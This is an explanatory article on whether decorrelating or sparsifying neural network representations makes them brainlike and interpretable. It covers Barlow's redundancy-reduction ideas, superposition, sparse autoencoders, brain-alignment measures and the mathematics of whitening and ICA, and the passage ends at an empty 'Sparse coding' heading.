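# Does decorrelating or sparsifying a neural network's representations make them more humanlike and legible?

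## The idea and the terms it depends on

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program loosely modelled on one, spreads its information about the world over many small parts working at once. Those parts often carry overlapping information, which is called redundancy. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have almost the same brightness, so two light-sensitive cells facing them carry mostly the same information. Decorrelating a network means changing it until the activity of its parts no longer rises and falls together. Sparsifying it means changing it until only a few parts are active at once, or until only a few connections remain.

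Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued since the 1950s that the senses reduce redundancy. Some machine-learning researchers hope that artificial networks trained to do the same will come to resemble the brain, and that people will be able to understand how they work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, at present, developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

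### Representations, units and features

When an artificial network processes an image or a sentence, each of its units takes on a number. A unit can be an artificial neuron, a channel, or one coordinate in a list. The nearest equivalent in a brain is a neuron and its firing rate. The representation of an input is the whole pattern of activity that the input produces. With 1,000 units, the representation is a list of 1,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one axis per unit.

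A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. These examples come from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, who said they were not confident in any single definition of "feature". A representation may encode a feature in one unit or in a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions across many units, such as a little of unit 3, twice as much of unit 40 and minus some of unit 712.

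A network can encode sensible features even if none of its units makes sense alone. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. If a random invertible linear transformation scrambles all the coordinates and the next weights undo the scrambling, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something different. Individual units deserve special attention only where the architecture singles them out, typically by applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Even then, features need not line up with units.

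### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Correlation measures how far two units, x and y, rise and fall together along a straight line:

ρ = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) · sd(y))

Here cov(x, y), the covariance, is the average product of the two units' deviations from their means, and sd is the standard deviation. ρ ranges from −1 to 1. A representation is decorrelated when ρ is at or near zero for every pair of units. Decorrelation pressure is any training term or constraint that pushes a network toward decorrelated representations.

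Whitening asks for more. The units must be uncorrelated and must also have equal variance, so that for the whole list of units z

var(z) = I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Giving each unit a variance of one is not enough, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, note, because rescaling leaves the correlations in place.

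Statistical independence means that the value of one unit tells an observer nothing whatever about the other:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y)

Statistical independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation, which rules out only linear relations. *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles* notes that methods that only decorrelate patches of natural images do not produce the small, oriented filters typical of simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Independent component analysis, which also reduces dependences beyond the pairwise ones, produces them.

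Activation sparsity concerns how many units are active for a given input. If ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries among m units, the condition is

‖z‖₀ ≪ m

Weight sparsity concerns the connections. If ‖W‖₀ counts the nonzero weights among all N weights, the condition is

‖W‖₀ ≪ N

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI set weight sparsity and activation sparsity separately in the same language model. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations were nonzero.

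White units are uncorrelated by definition, and independent units are uncorrelated if their variances are finite. Apart from these two implications, each of these properties can hold without the others, as some toy cases show.

| Two units, x and y | Uncorrelated | White | Independent | Sparsely active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and y = x² | yes | no | no | no |
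| Two separate coin tosses, each scored −1 or 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Two separate dice, one with its score multiplied by ten | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both units fire on the same 1 input in 100, otherwise neither | no | no | no | yes |

In the top row, x determines y exactly, but their correlation is zero because high values of y occur equally often with high and low values of x. Rescaling the pair to equal variance would make it white, but x would still determine y.

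Weight sparsity describes a network's wiring rather than its activity, so the table omits it. A layer in which each unit copies one unit of the layer below has very few nonzero weights but passes on every correlation unchanged. A densely wired layer whose units have high firing thresholds may have almost no active units. However, Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also made activity sparser in the residual stream, the running total that successive layers of the model read from and add to.

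### Superposition, polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Superposition means storing more features than there are units by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then recover the list. With two units and five features that were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, no longer all at right angles. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. But rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step at the output can remove small amounts of interference. A purely linear version of the network never used superposition. Sparsity here describes the features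 rather than the units, and two units that share five rare features are active more often than two units with one rare feature each. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, and in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still treated it as open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful.

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to one recognizable feature. Superposition may cause polysemanticity, but the two are distinct, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses. Suppose a network stores two features in two units, along directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units are polysemantic, even though there is no superposition, since there are as many units as features. *From Approximation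 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the feature directions, so the two need not match. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers have found units that respond to several kinds of feature in both biological and artificial networks.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the activity of a first in order to undo superposition. An encoder turns the activity h into a much longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds the activity as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a constant offset and the columns of D form a dictionary of directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective, which is to minimize the average of

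‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is a penalty on activity in z, with λ setting its strength. Ideally, only a few entries of z are active for any input, and each stands for one feature. An SAE is a way to read a model without changing it, whereas sparsity pressure during training changes the model itself. The objective rewards only accurate rebuilding and sparsity, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether the entries match the structure researchers wanted to find. Sharkey and colleagues say that sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability. For example, an entry for "words beginning with e" can stay inactive on "elephant" because a separate elephant entry already covers that word. The rebuilding also loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million entries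 into GPT-4 worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Where the idea came from

In an early demonstration, described in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954), the psychologist Fred Attneave divided a picture of a black ink bottle on a brown desk against a white wall into 4,000 cells. He asked six people to guess the colour of each cell, guessing again until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but his subjects each made between 13 and 26, mostly where colours changed and where outlines turned a corner. He estimated that the picture was at least 97.5% redundant, and concluded that a major function of perception is probably to "strip away some of the redundancy of stimulation" and describe the scene more compactly than the senses receive it.

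In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the relay stations of the senses recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the share of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. He assumed that nerve fibres could vary only in how often they fired, so reducing redundancy meant using fewer impulses. The relays would do this by encoding common inputs with few impulses and keeping the outputs that need many impulses for rare inputs. Later work developed the proposal into the theory of efficient coding, which holds that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural input as their limits allow.

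Barlow's smallest example shows that a code can be better by his standard even though one of its units is harder to explain than any of the inputs. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay. Both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. Suppose (the numbers are invented for illustration) that out of 1,000 moments neither fires in 900, A fires alone in 40, both fire in 55, and B fires alone in 5. The reversible code with the fewest impulses uses none for the most common input, one for each of the next two, and two for the rarest, B alone, which makes both output fibres fire. Total impulses fall from 155 to 105, and the correlation between the two fibres falls from about 0.71 to about 0.05. One output fibre now fires whenever B does, and the other fires whenever A and B differ. Barlow observed that the second fibre can't be described adequately in terms of either input alone, and he listed,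 as a prediction of his hypothesis, that outputs may correspond to rather complex features of the input.

Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of the idea. He judged that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression. One reason was that about two million fibres run from the two human eyes to the brain, while V1 alone has perhaps a billion neurons. Capacity seems to grow along the way, and since no later stage can create information about the scene, redundancy must grow too. His other reason was that an animal that learns has to count how often things happen, and in a compressed code most neurons are active for many different inputs, which makes the counts less reliable. In a simple model that he built with Tony Gardner-Medwin, reliably counting how often each of R input states occurred took about R elements,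 although log₂ R are enough to tell the states apart. For 1,000 states, that means about 1,000 elements to count them and 10 to tell them apart.

Barlow instead recommended a code that makes hidden redundancy explicit, with many neurons, few of them active at a time, and each ideally independent of the others. People often mention sparsity and independence together with compression, but Barlow's later work supports the first two and gives little support for compressing a representation until no redundancy remains.

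Machine learning researchers took up the idea in several forms. Barlow had already argued in *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) that a representation with independent elements makes later learning easier, because a learner can then attach associations to logical combinations of elements. The most direct borrowing is *Barlow Twins* (2021), a method named after him that trains image networks without labels and includes a term that decorrelates their outputs. Sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse models have more varied origins. Their designers mostly say they are trying to solve superposition, which Elhage and colleagues relate both to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, and to older ideas about distributed codes in neuroscience.

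### The argument in four premises

Put together, the hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. Brains decorrelate or sparsify their input.
2. Artificial networks under the same pressure learn features like the brain's.
3. Those features are ones that people recognize.
4. The pressure costs little capability.

The two options in premise 1 are distinct. A brain area could do either without the other, and the retina need not do what the cortex does. Premise 2 is about brain alignment, meaning how well a network's representation predicts or matches recorded brain activity. It does not follow from premise 1. On Barlow's account, the best code depends on how often each input occurs and on the limits of the channel, so a network with different inputs or limits could fit the same principle and end up with different features.

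Premise 3 is about legibility, meaning whether people can recognize what a unit or circuit responds to or does. It could fail even if premise 2 held completely. If many of the brain's neurons are polysemantic, a network that copied them faithfully would also be hard to read. Premise 4 is about what researchers call the interpretability tax, the capability lost when a model becomes more legible. Gao and colleagues, who favour the approach, warn that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best models.

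The list also leaves out a step between premises 2 and 3. Decorrelation pressure acts on the relations between units, but people who try to read a network usually look at units one at a time and ask what each responds to. The argument therefore needs a reason why removing the overlap between units should leave one recognizable feature in each. Barlow's relay shows that it doesn't have to. The mathematics of whitening doesn't provide a reason either, because, as Kessy and colleagues explain, infinitely many different sets of units satisfy the whitening condition for the same data.

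## What "humanlike" and "legible" mean and how they are measured

Researchers call a network's representation humanlike in at least three senses: it predicts recordings of brain activity, it reproduces people's judgements of which things are alike, or its single units are tuned like single neurons. A unit's tuning is how its activity varies from one input to the next. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) uses "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, a definition that covers all three senses.

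"Legible" can mean that people can recognize what a unit responds to, or that they can trace a behaviour to a small circuit, meaning a few units and connections that are enough to produce it. To test recognition, experimenters can show people images that strongly activate a unit and ask them to pick out another image that does the same. To test for a small circuit, they can remove as much of the network as possible without losing the behaviour and count what is left. Neither kind of legibility guarantees the other, because a small circuit may consist of units that nobody can name, and a network of recognizable units may still use thousands of them for a simple task.

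Similarity judgements are the oldest of these tools. Psychologists ask people how alike various things are, then use multidimensional scaling to place the things on a map, with more similar ones closer together. A network passes the test if its distances between the same things agree with the human ones. Researchers often first fit a linear transformation of the network's features to the human data, which improves the agreement. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that this flexibility can rank the wrong model first, even with massive amounts of behavioural data.

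### Three ways to compare a network with a brain

The measures of brain alignment start from the same kind of data. Researchers show the same inputs to a network and to a person or animal, and record the responses in two tables with one row per input. Each column is a unit in the network's table and, in most human studies, a voxel in the brain's table. A voxel is a small cube of brain tissue whose activity a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner records as a single number. In one widely used dataset, voxels are 1.8 millimetres wide. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, so a unit can match a voxel without matching any neuron in it.

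Linear regression predicts each voxel from all the units together. For a voxel y and units x₁ to x_N, the researcher looks for weights that bring

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

as close as possible to the recorded responses on one part of the inputs, usually with a penalty on large weights. The fitted weights then predict the voxel's responses to inputs left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over voxels. Many studies also divide it by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that the noise in the recordings allows.

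Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without pairing units with voxels. For every pair of inputs, the researcher calculates how differently the network responds to the two, for example as the distance between the two activity patterns. With 1,000 images, this gives a list of 499,500 numbers, one for each pair. The researcher does the same calculation on the brain data, and the score is the correlation between the two lists.

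Matching compares units one at a time. Its simplest form, semi-matching, pairs each unit or voxel in one system with the most strongly correlated unit in the other and averages the correlations. An early study of this kind, *Convergent Learning* (2015), compared independently trained image networks and found near-perfect partners for some units and none for others. The flaw in semi-matching is that a network with enough units tends to look similar to any other system. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with two small networks that have nothing in common and a third, twice as large, that contains copies of the units of both. The large network scores 1 against each of the small ones.

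Their remedy is soft matching, in which every unit must take part equally. If the networks have N_x and N_y units, each unit on one side has 1/N_x of a share to hand out and each unit on the other must receive 1/N_y. The score is

s = max over P of Σ P_ij · corr(x_i, y_j)

where P_ij is the share that unit i gives to unit j. With equally many units on both sides, this amounts to the best one-to-one pairing. In the example, the large network now scores only 0.5 against each small one, because half of its units have no real counterpart.

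### What happens when the units are rotated

Rotating a representation replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all the units, in such a way that the distances between inputs stay the same. Take two features, f₁ and f₂, that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A has one unit for each. Network B has the same features turned by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

b₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Regression from A to B gives a perfect score, because the weights can reproduce the two formulas. RSA also gives a perfect score, because no distance has changed. Soft matching gives only 1/√2, or about 0.71, because every unit of A correlates at that strength, up to sign, with every unit of B. Both networks are white and hold the same information, but if f₁ and f₂ are things that people recognize, only A's units are easy to name.

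| Change to the network's units | Regression (no penalty) | RSA on distances | Soft matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting them in a different order | same score | same score | same score |
| Rotating the axes | same score | same score | score changes |
| Any other invertible linear mixing | same score | score changes | score changes |

This limits what an experiment on decorrelation can show. Whitening a trained layer is normally an invertible linear transformation, so it can't change the layer's score under plain regression. It may change the RSA score, but every whitened version of a layer gets the same RSA score because the versions differ only by rotations and reflections. If encouraging decorrelation during training raises either score, it has changed the information in the layer or the distances between its representations of inputs. The higher score would not show that individual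 units have become more like individual neurons, or that people could interpret them.

### Whether real networks have preferred axes

Regression and RSA are insensitive to rotation, which matters mainly when a network puts its features on particular axes. Khosla and Williams began with a clear example. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 64 filters, many of which detect edges at particular angles. After they applied a random rotation to the set of 64 filters, hardly any edge detectors remained, though RSA would treat the two sets as equivalent.

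Deeper layers are harder to judge by eye, so Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the representation of one of two trained networks and measured the soft-matching score. The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, both for networks that differed only in their random starting weights and for networks with different architectures or training images. The networks' axes therefore align more than expected by chance, though far from completely. One likely reason is that the networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

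The choice of measure also changed conclusions about the brain. The same study compared four image classifiers with fMRI recordings from three streams of the human visual system. Regression scores differed little between networks or between streams. Under soft matching, convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, were closer to the brain than vision transformers, which process the image as a sequence of patches. All four networks were also closest to the ventral stream, which neuroscientists associate with recognizing objects. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, later reported axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks, and between networks and brains.

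The effect is weaker in language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied nine people who had read up to 627 sentences, and matched each voxel in their language areas to the single best unit in each of 12 models. Randomly rotating a model's axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in another. The correlation fell in all 12 models in both experiments. But even a correlation of 0.07 means that one unit accounts for only about half a percent of a voxel's variation. Rotations chosen to maximize the match also did better than the original axes in every model. In the models tracked through training, the original axes' advantage over random rotations was close to zero at the start and grew over time.

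de Varda and colleagues separate two claims that are easy to run together. One is that an axis recurs across separately trained systems, and the other is that it corresponds to something people can interpret. They found some evidence for both, since the original axes also matched grammatical and word-meaning features better than rotated ones did. But they stress that an axis can be special without being monosemantic. A unit that answers to the same odd mixture of things in every model, and in the brain as well, would be humanlike in the strictest sense and still illegible.

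*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the choice of measure hardly matters for hard tasks, because these tasks have so few solutions that networks that perform well must have matching representations, down to single units. The results above suggest that present networks are some way from this, since regression and soft matching ranked the same four classifiers differently, and the best rotation beat the original axes in all 12 language models.

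### How superposition lowers the scores

Two networks can also hold the same features and get a low score because they pack them into units differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this costs under one-to-one matching. Suppose that the features are white, that one network has a pure unit for feature f₁, and that the other has a unit that mixes three features equally:

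y = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/√3

Dividing by √3 keeps the variance of y at one. Since f₁ is uncorrelated with f₂ and f₃, only the first term contributes to the correlation:

corr(f₁, y) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

A unit that mixes n features equally has a correlation of 1/√n with a pure unit, which represents only one of those features. This is 0.5 for four features and about 0.32 for ten. The correlation can be even lower if both networks mix features. For example, if a unit in one network mixes features 1 and 2 and a unit in the other mixes features 2 and 3, their correlation is only 0.5, compared with 0.71 between a two-feature unit and a pure one. Longon and colleagues also showed that the score would return to 1 if a method could recover the original features perfectly from both networks. Perfect recovery requires features that are rare enough and packed in a way that keeps different combinations distinct.

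Longon and colleagues then tested the idea on toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each model had to compress 64 features, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. For each size, they trained two copies from different random starting points. The copies arranged their shared features differently, and almost no unit in one copy mixed those features in closely the same way as a unit in the other. They next trained a separate SAE with 64 entries on each copy and compared those entries instead of the units. Soft-matching scores rose sharply for the models with 16 and 32 units, approaching 1 at 32 units, but fell for those with 8. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-unit copies had learned different features, which would leave little hidden agreement to find.

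Results on full-size image networks were more mixed. In a vision transformer, replacing units with SAE entries raised the soft-matching score between two separately trained copies at both depths tested. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, the same replacement raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers hold simpler features with less superposition to undo, so the SAE's reconstruction errors lower the score more than undoing superposition raises it.

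Regression scores generally rose when the SAE entries of one network predicted the raw units of another. When SAE entries predicted the other network's SAE entries, scores mostly fell below those for raw units, and only the toy model with 32 units improved. Regression can recombine the source's SAE features to match the target's raw units, so only the source needs an SAE. Using one on the target as well adds a second set of errors.

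The comparison with the brain used the direction that works, predicting voxels from SAE entries. The voxels came from the high-level ventral stream of people looking at photographs. In the one person Longon and colleagues report in detail, the score rose by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and three others showed similar patterns. Regression gives the same score whichever way the axes point, so turning them could not have produced the gain, and the gain is not evidence that the brain, too, keeps its features on separate axes. The gain must come from the SAE's nonlinear step, which keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and from the longer list of entries that this produces. The comparisons between networks used untrained SAEs of the same size to control for the extra length and sparsity. Longon and colleagues accept that an SAE might construct new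 representations rather than uncover old ones. These networks were also not trained to be sparse or decorrelated, so the result doesn't show that such training would make a network more brainlike.

Superposition also affects RSA and regression, even though neither depends on the axes, because it does more than rotate a representation. It causes interference that makes inputs with nothing in common look slightly alike, and which inputs look alike differs from network to network. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that when two networks pack the same n features into m units along unrelated random directions, their RSA score is roughly m/n for m much smaller than n. With 1,000 features in 100 units, the score would be about 0.09, even though both networks represent exactly the same features. In simulations, pairs of networks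 that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the pairs that shared all of them packed their features more tightly.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random directions are the worst case. Networks trained on similar tasks may pack their features in similar ways. The proof also assumes that features are uncorrelated, though real features are often correlated. When Liu and colleagues compared pretrained image models, SAE entries predicted the other model's activity better than raw units did in most cases, but they did not test brain recordings. Khosla is an author of nearly all the studies on axes and superposition described here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

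### Strong signals and important ones

All of these scores give the most weight to whatever varies most. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using small networks that learned two unrelated tasks at once: an easy one, reporting the value of one input, and a hard one, saying whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks did both perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy task accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard task for about 5%.

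RSA therefore made a network that did both tasks look very similar to one that did only the easy task, and very different from one that did only the hard task. In another comparison, networks trained on hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues add that soft matching has the same weakness because it relies on correlations between units. They also question noise ceilings based on how well one person's brain predicts another's. Two brains might do the same hard computation in incompatible ways, and a network could then reach the ceiling without doing that computation.

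### Brains that are hard to read

A representation may be humanlike without being legible. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and it is the biological counterpart of polysemanticity. A faithful copy of these neurons would pass the strictest test of brain alignment and still be hard to read, though the recordings came from monkeys rather than people.

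Mixing may also be useful. Suppose an animal should respond when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and neurons A and B each follow a different lamp. Comparing a weighted sum of A and B with a threshold cannot give the right answer in all four cases. If a third neuron, C, fires only when both lamps are lit, then A + B − 2C equals 1 when exactly one lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. C is a nonlinear mixture, because its response is not a sum of separate responses to the two lamps. A neuron that fired at a rate of A + B would be a linear mixture and would not help.

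It is less clear how often prefrontal neurons mix features in the useful, nonlinear way. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes the mixing as nonlinear and says experiments have found linear mixing only marginally. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* found instead that neurons responding to both a cue's location and a reward's size mostly added the two together, with little sign of a nonlinear interaction. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some neurons that didn't mix, responding only to a number or only to a decision, alongside others that combined them. An analyst can in principle undo linear mixing by choosing better axes, provided there are at least as many neurons as features. A neuron like C is different because the combination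 is what makes it useful.

### Correct computation on unreadable contents

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it first, to show that a system can also work perfectly while its contents mean nothing to an observer. A very simple version (the numbers are invented for illustration) can add, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. To hide the number 3, its owner adds a random secret key, say 58, and gets 61. To hide 4, the owner adds a new key, 77, and gets 81. A second person, who has neither key, adds 61 and 81 to get 142 and keeps 42. The owner adds the two keys to get 135, keeps 35, and subtracts that from 42 to get the answer, 7. If every key from 0 to 99 is equally likely, the second person learns nothing from 61 about whether the original was 3 or 90.

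Fully homomorphic encryption allows any combination of additions and multiplications to be carried out on encrypted values. At each step the system holds an encrypted value that would decrypt to the correct intermediate result, so its computation corresponds exactly to an ordinary, readable one. Yet a linear regression from the encrypted values to the readable ones would find no relationship, and a person looking for inputs that make a given encrypted value large would find no pattern. Correct behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a legible representation, or one that resembles another system's under any of the usual measures.

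The computation in the example is also legible in one sense but not the other, because the second person knows the whole circuit, a single addition, but can't tell which numbers were added. Nobody has suggested that brains or ordinary trained networks encrypt their contents in this way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such computation is generally too slow for many practical uses, and take this as a hint that practical limits push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

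## Why decorrelation alone does not yield meaningful units

The smallest useful example of whitening has two inputs, such as two light-sensitive cells facing neighbouring points in a scene. Suppose that their signals, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. With a semicolon between the rows, the covariance matrix is

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

The two signals mostly rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. The variance is 1.8 along the direction (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and 0.2 along (x₁ − x₂)/√2. These two numbers are the eigenvalues of Σ. Whitening divides the signal along each direction by its standard deviation, about 1.34 for the sum and 0.45 for the difference. Turning the result back to the original axes gives

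z₁ = 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂

z₂ = 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁

The variance of z₁ is 1.49² + 0.75² − 2 · 0.8 · 1.49 · 0.75, which is 1 apart from rounding, and the covariance of z₁ and z₂ is 0. Each output takes its own input and subtracts the neighbouring input at half the weight, rather like the retina's centre-surround cells, which compare a spot with its surroundings.

Statisticians call this symmetric whitening, or ZCA. Kessy and colleagues proved that it keeps the outputs closer to the inputs, in total squared distance, than any other whitening method. In the example, each output still correlates at 0.89 with its own input. So z₁ is nearly as easy to name as x₁, but only because x₁ was already easy to name. Symmetric whitening would also keep the outputs close to the inputs if the inputs were polysemantic.

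Other standard methods give different units for the same two inputs.

| Whitening method | One unit | The other unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric (ZCA) | 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂ | 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁ |
| Principal components (PCA) | 0.53(x₁ + x₂) | 1.58(x₁ − x₂) |
| Cholesky | 1.67x₁ − 1.33x₂ | x₂ |

All three pairs are white, but their units represent different things. The PCA version has one unit for overall brightness and one for contrast, while the Cholesky version leaves one input unchanged and makes all the changes to the other.

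### Every rotation of a white code is white

The three rows of the table are examples of a general fact. Let z be any white code, so that var(z) = I, and let Q be a rotation matrix, which means that QQᵀ = I. The rotated code u = Qz has the covariance matrix

var(u) = Q var(z) Qᵀ = Q I Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I

so it is white too. Kessy and colleagues also give the converse: every matrix that whitens the data has the form QΣ^(−1/2), where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. An objective that depends only on variances and covariances therefore has the same value for a code with one unit per recognizable feature and for a code in which every unit mixes all of them.

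Whitening decorrelates the units and equalizes their variances, but many different sets of units satisfy this. A matrix that turns n inputs into n units contains n² numbers. Whitening imposes n(n + 1)/2 conditions on them, one for each variance and each pair of units, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 free. With two inputs, the only free number is an angle. With 1,000 inputs, 499,500 of the million numbers remain free.

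If the network can rescale its units, even more codes qualify when the variances don't have to be equal, because stretching or shrinking the units of a white code leaves them uncorrelated. PCA finds definite axes by requiring perpendicular directions and ranking them by variance, provided no two variances are equal. But the axes of greatest variation need not be the meaningful ones. In the example with two cells, they would be the sum and the difference, whatever had caused the correlation.

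The same argument applies to the decorrelation penalties that researchers use in training. The Barlow Twins loss, for example, compares a network's outputs for two altered versions of the same image. It pushes the correlation between matching outputs towards 1 and between different outputs towards 0. Once the correlations reach those values, rotating both sets of outputs by the same Q does not change the loss. A trained network may still have preferred axes, as in the soft matching experiments, but those axes must come from something other than the decorrelation term.

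### How sparse signals break the tie

Suppose two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, are each zero 90% of the time. When a signal is active, it has a fixed size and a random sign. For the variance to be 1, the size must be √10, or about 3.16. The mean absolute activity of each signal is then 0.1 · 3.16, or about 0.32, and the two sum to about 0.63.

Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These units are as white as the originals, but whenever exactly one signal is active, which happens 18% of the time, both units respond. In the 1% of cases in which both signals are active, one unit responds strongly and the other cancels to zero. Each unit is therefore active 18.5% of the time (it would be 19% without the exact cancellations), and the summed mean absolute activity is

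0.18 · 2 · 2.24 + 0.01 · 4.47 ≈ 0.85

A penalty on absolute activity is lower on the original axes than on rotated ones, so a learner that minimizes it while keeping the units uncorrelated and their variances equal will recover the original axes.

A sparsity penalty cannot identify the original signals if they are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent Gaussian signals with unit variance depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre. Rotating the signals therefore leaves their distribution unchanged, so neither a sparsity penalty nor any other statistic can distinguish one rotation from another.

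### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, or ICA, turns this observation into a general method. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices:

x = As

Here s is the list of original signals, A is an unknown matrix of weights, and x is what the microphones record. The task is to find A and s from x alone, assuming the signals are independent.

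One common procedure first whitens the recordings, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then searches for the direction along which the whitened data look least Gaussian, takes the signal along that direction as one of the originals, and searches again among directions uncorrelated with it. This works because, as the central limit theorem suggests, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions should each contain a single signal.

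A standard measure of distance from a Gaussian is kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, positive for signals that are mostly near zero with occasional large values, and negative for signals whose values are spread evenly. If two independent signals have excess kurtosis k₁ and k₂, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two units that each have excess kurtosis (k₁ + k₂)/4. The table compares three pairs of signals, all with unit variance.

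| Two independent signals | Summed mean absolute activity, original axes | Same, after 45° rotation | Kurtosis of each unit, original axes | Same, after 45° rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonzero 10% of the time | 0.63 | 0.85 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin tosses, scored −1 or 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | −2 | −1 |

In the coin-toss example, sparsity and independence lead to different units. After the rotation, exactly one of the two units is active on every toss, so a sparsity penalty would select the mixed units over the separate coins. ICA based on the absolute value of the kurtosis recovers the separate coins, because that value is 2 for them and 1 for the mixed units. (Hyvärinen and Oja use the rotated pattern, apart from its scale, to illustrate signals that are uncorrelated but not independent.) A sparsity penalty can find the original signals if they were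 sparse, but otherwise it may select mixtures of them.

ICA can't recover the order, scale or sign of the signals, but these matter little for legibility. It works only if at most one signal is Gaussian. On natural scenes, ICA produces filters like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1 (the region each cell responds to, and the pattern within it). Bell and Sejnowski found that its outputs on these scenes were also sparser than those of PCA and symmetric whitening.

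### Sparse coding

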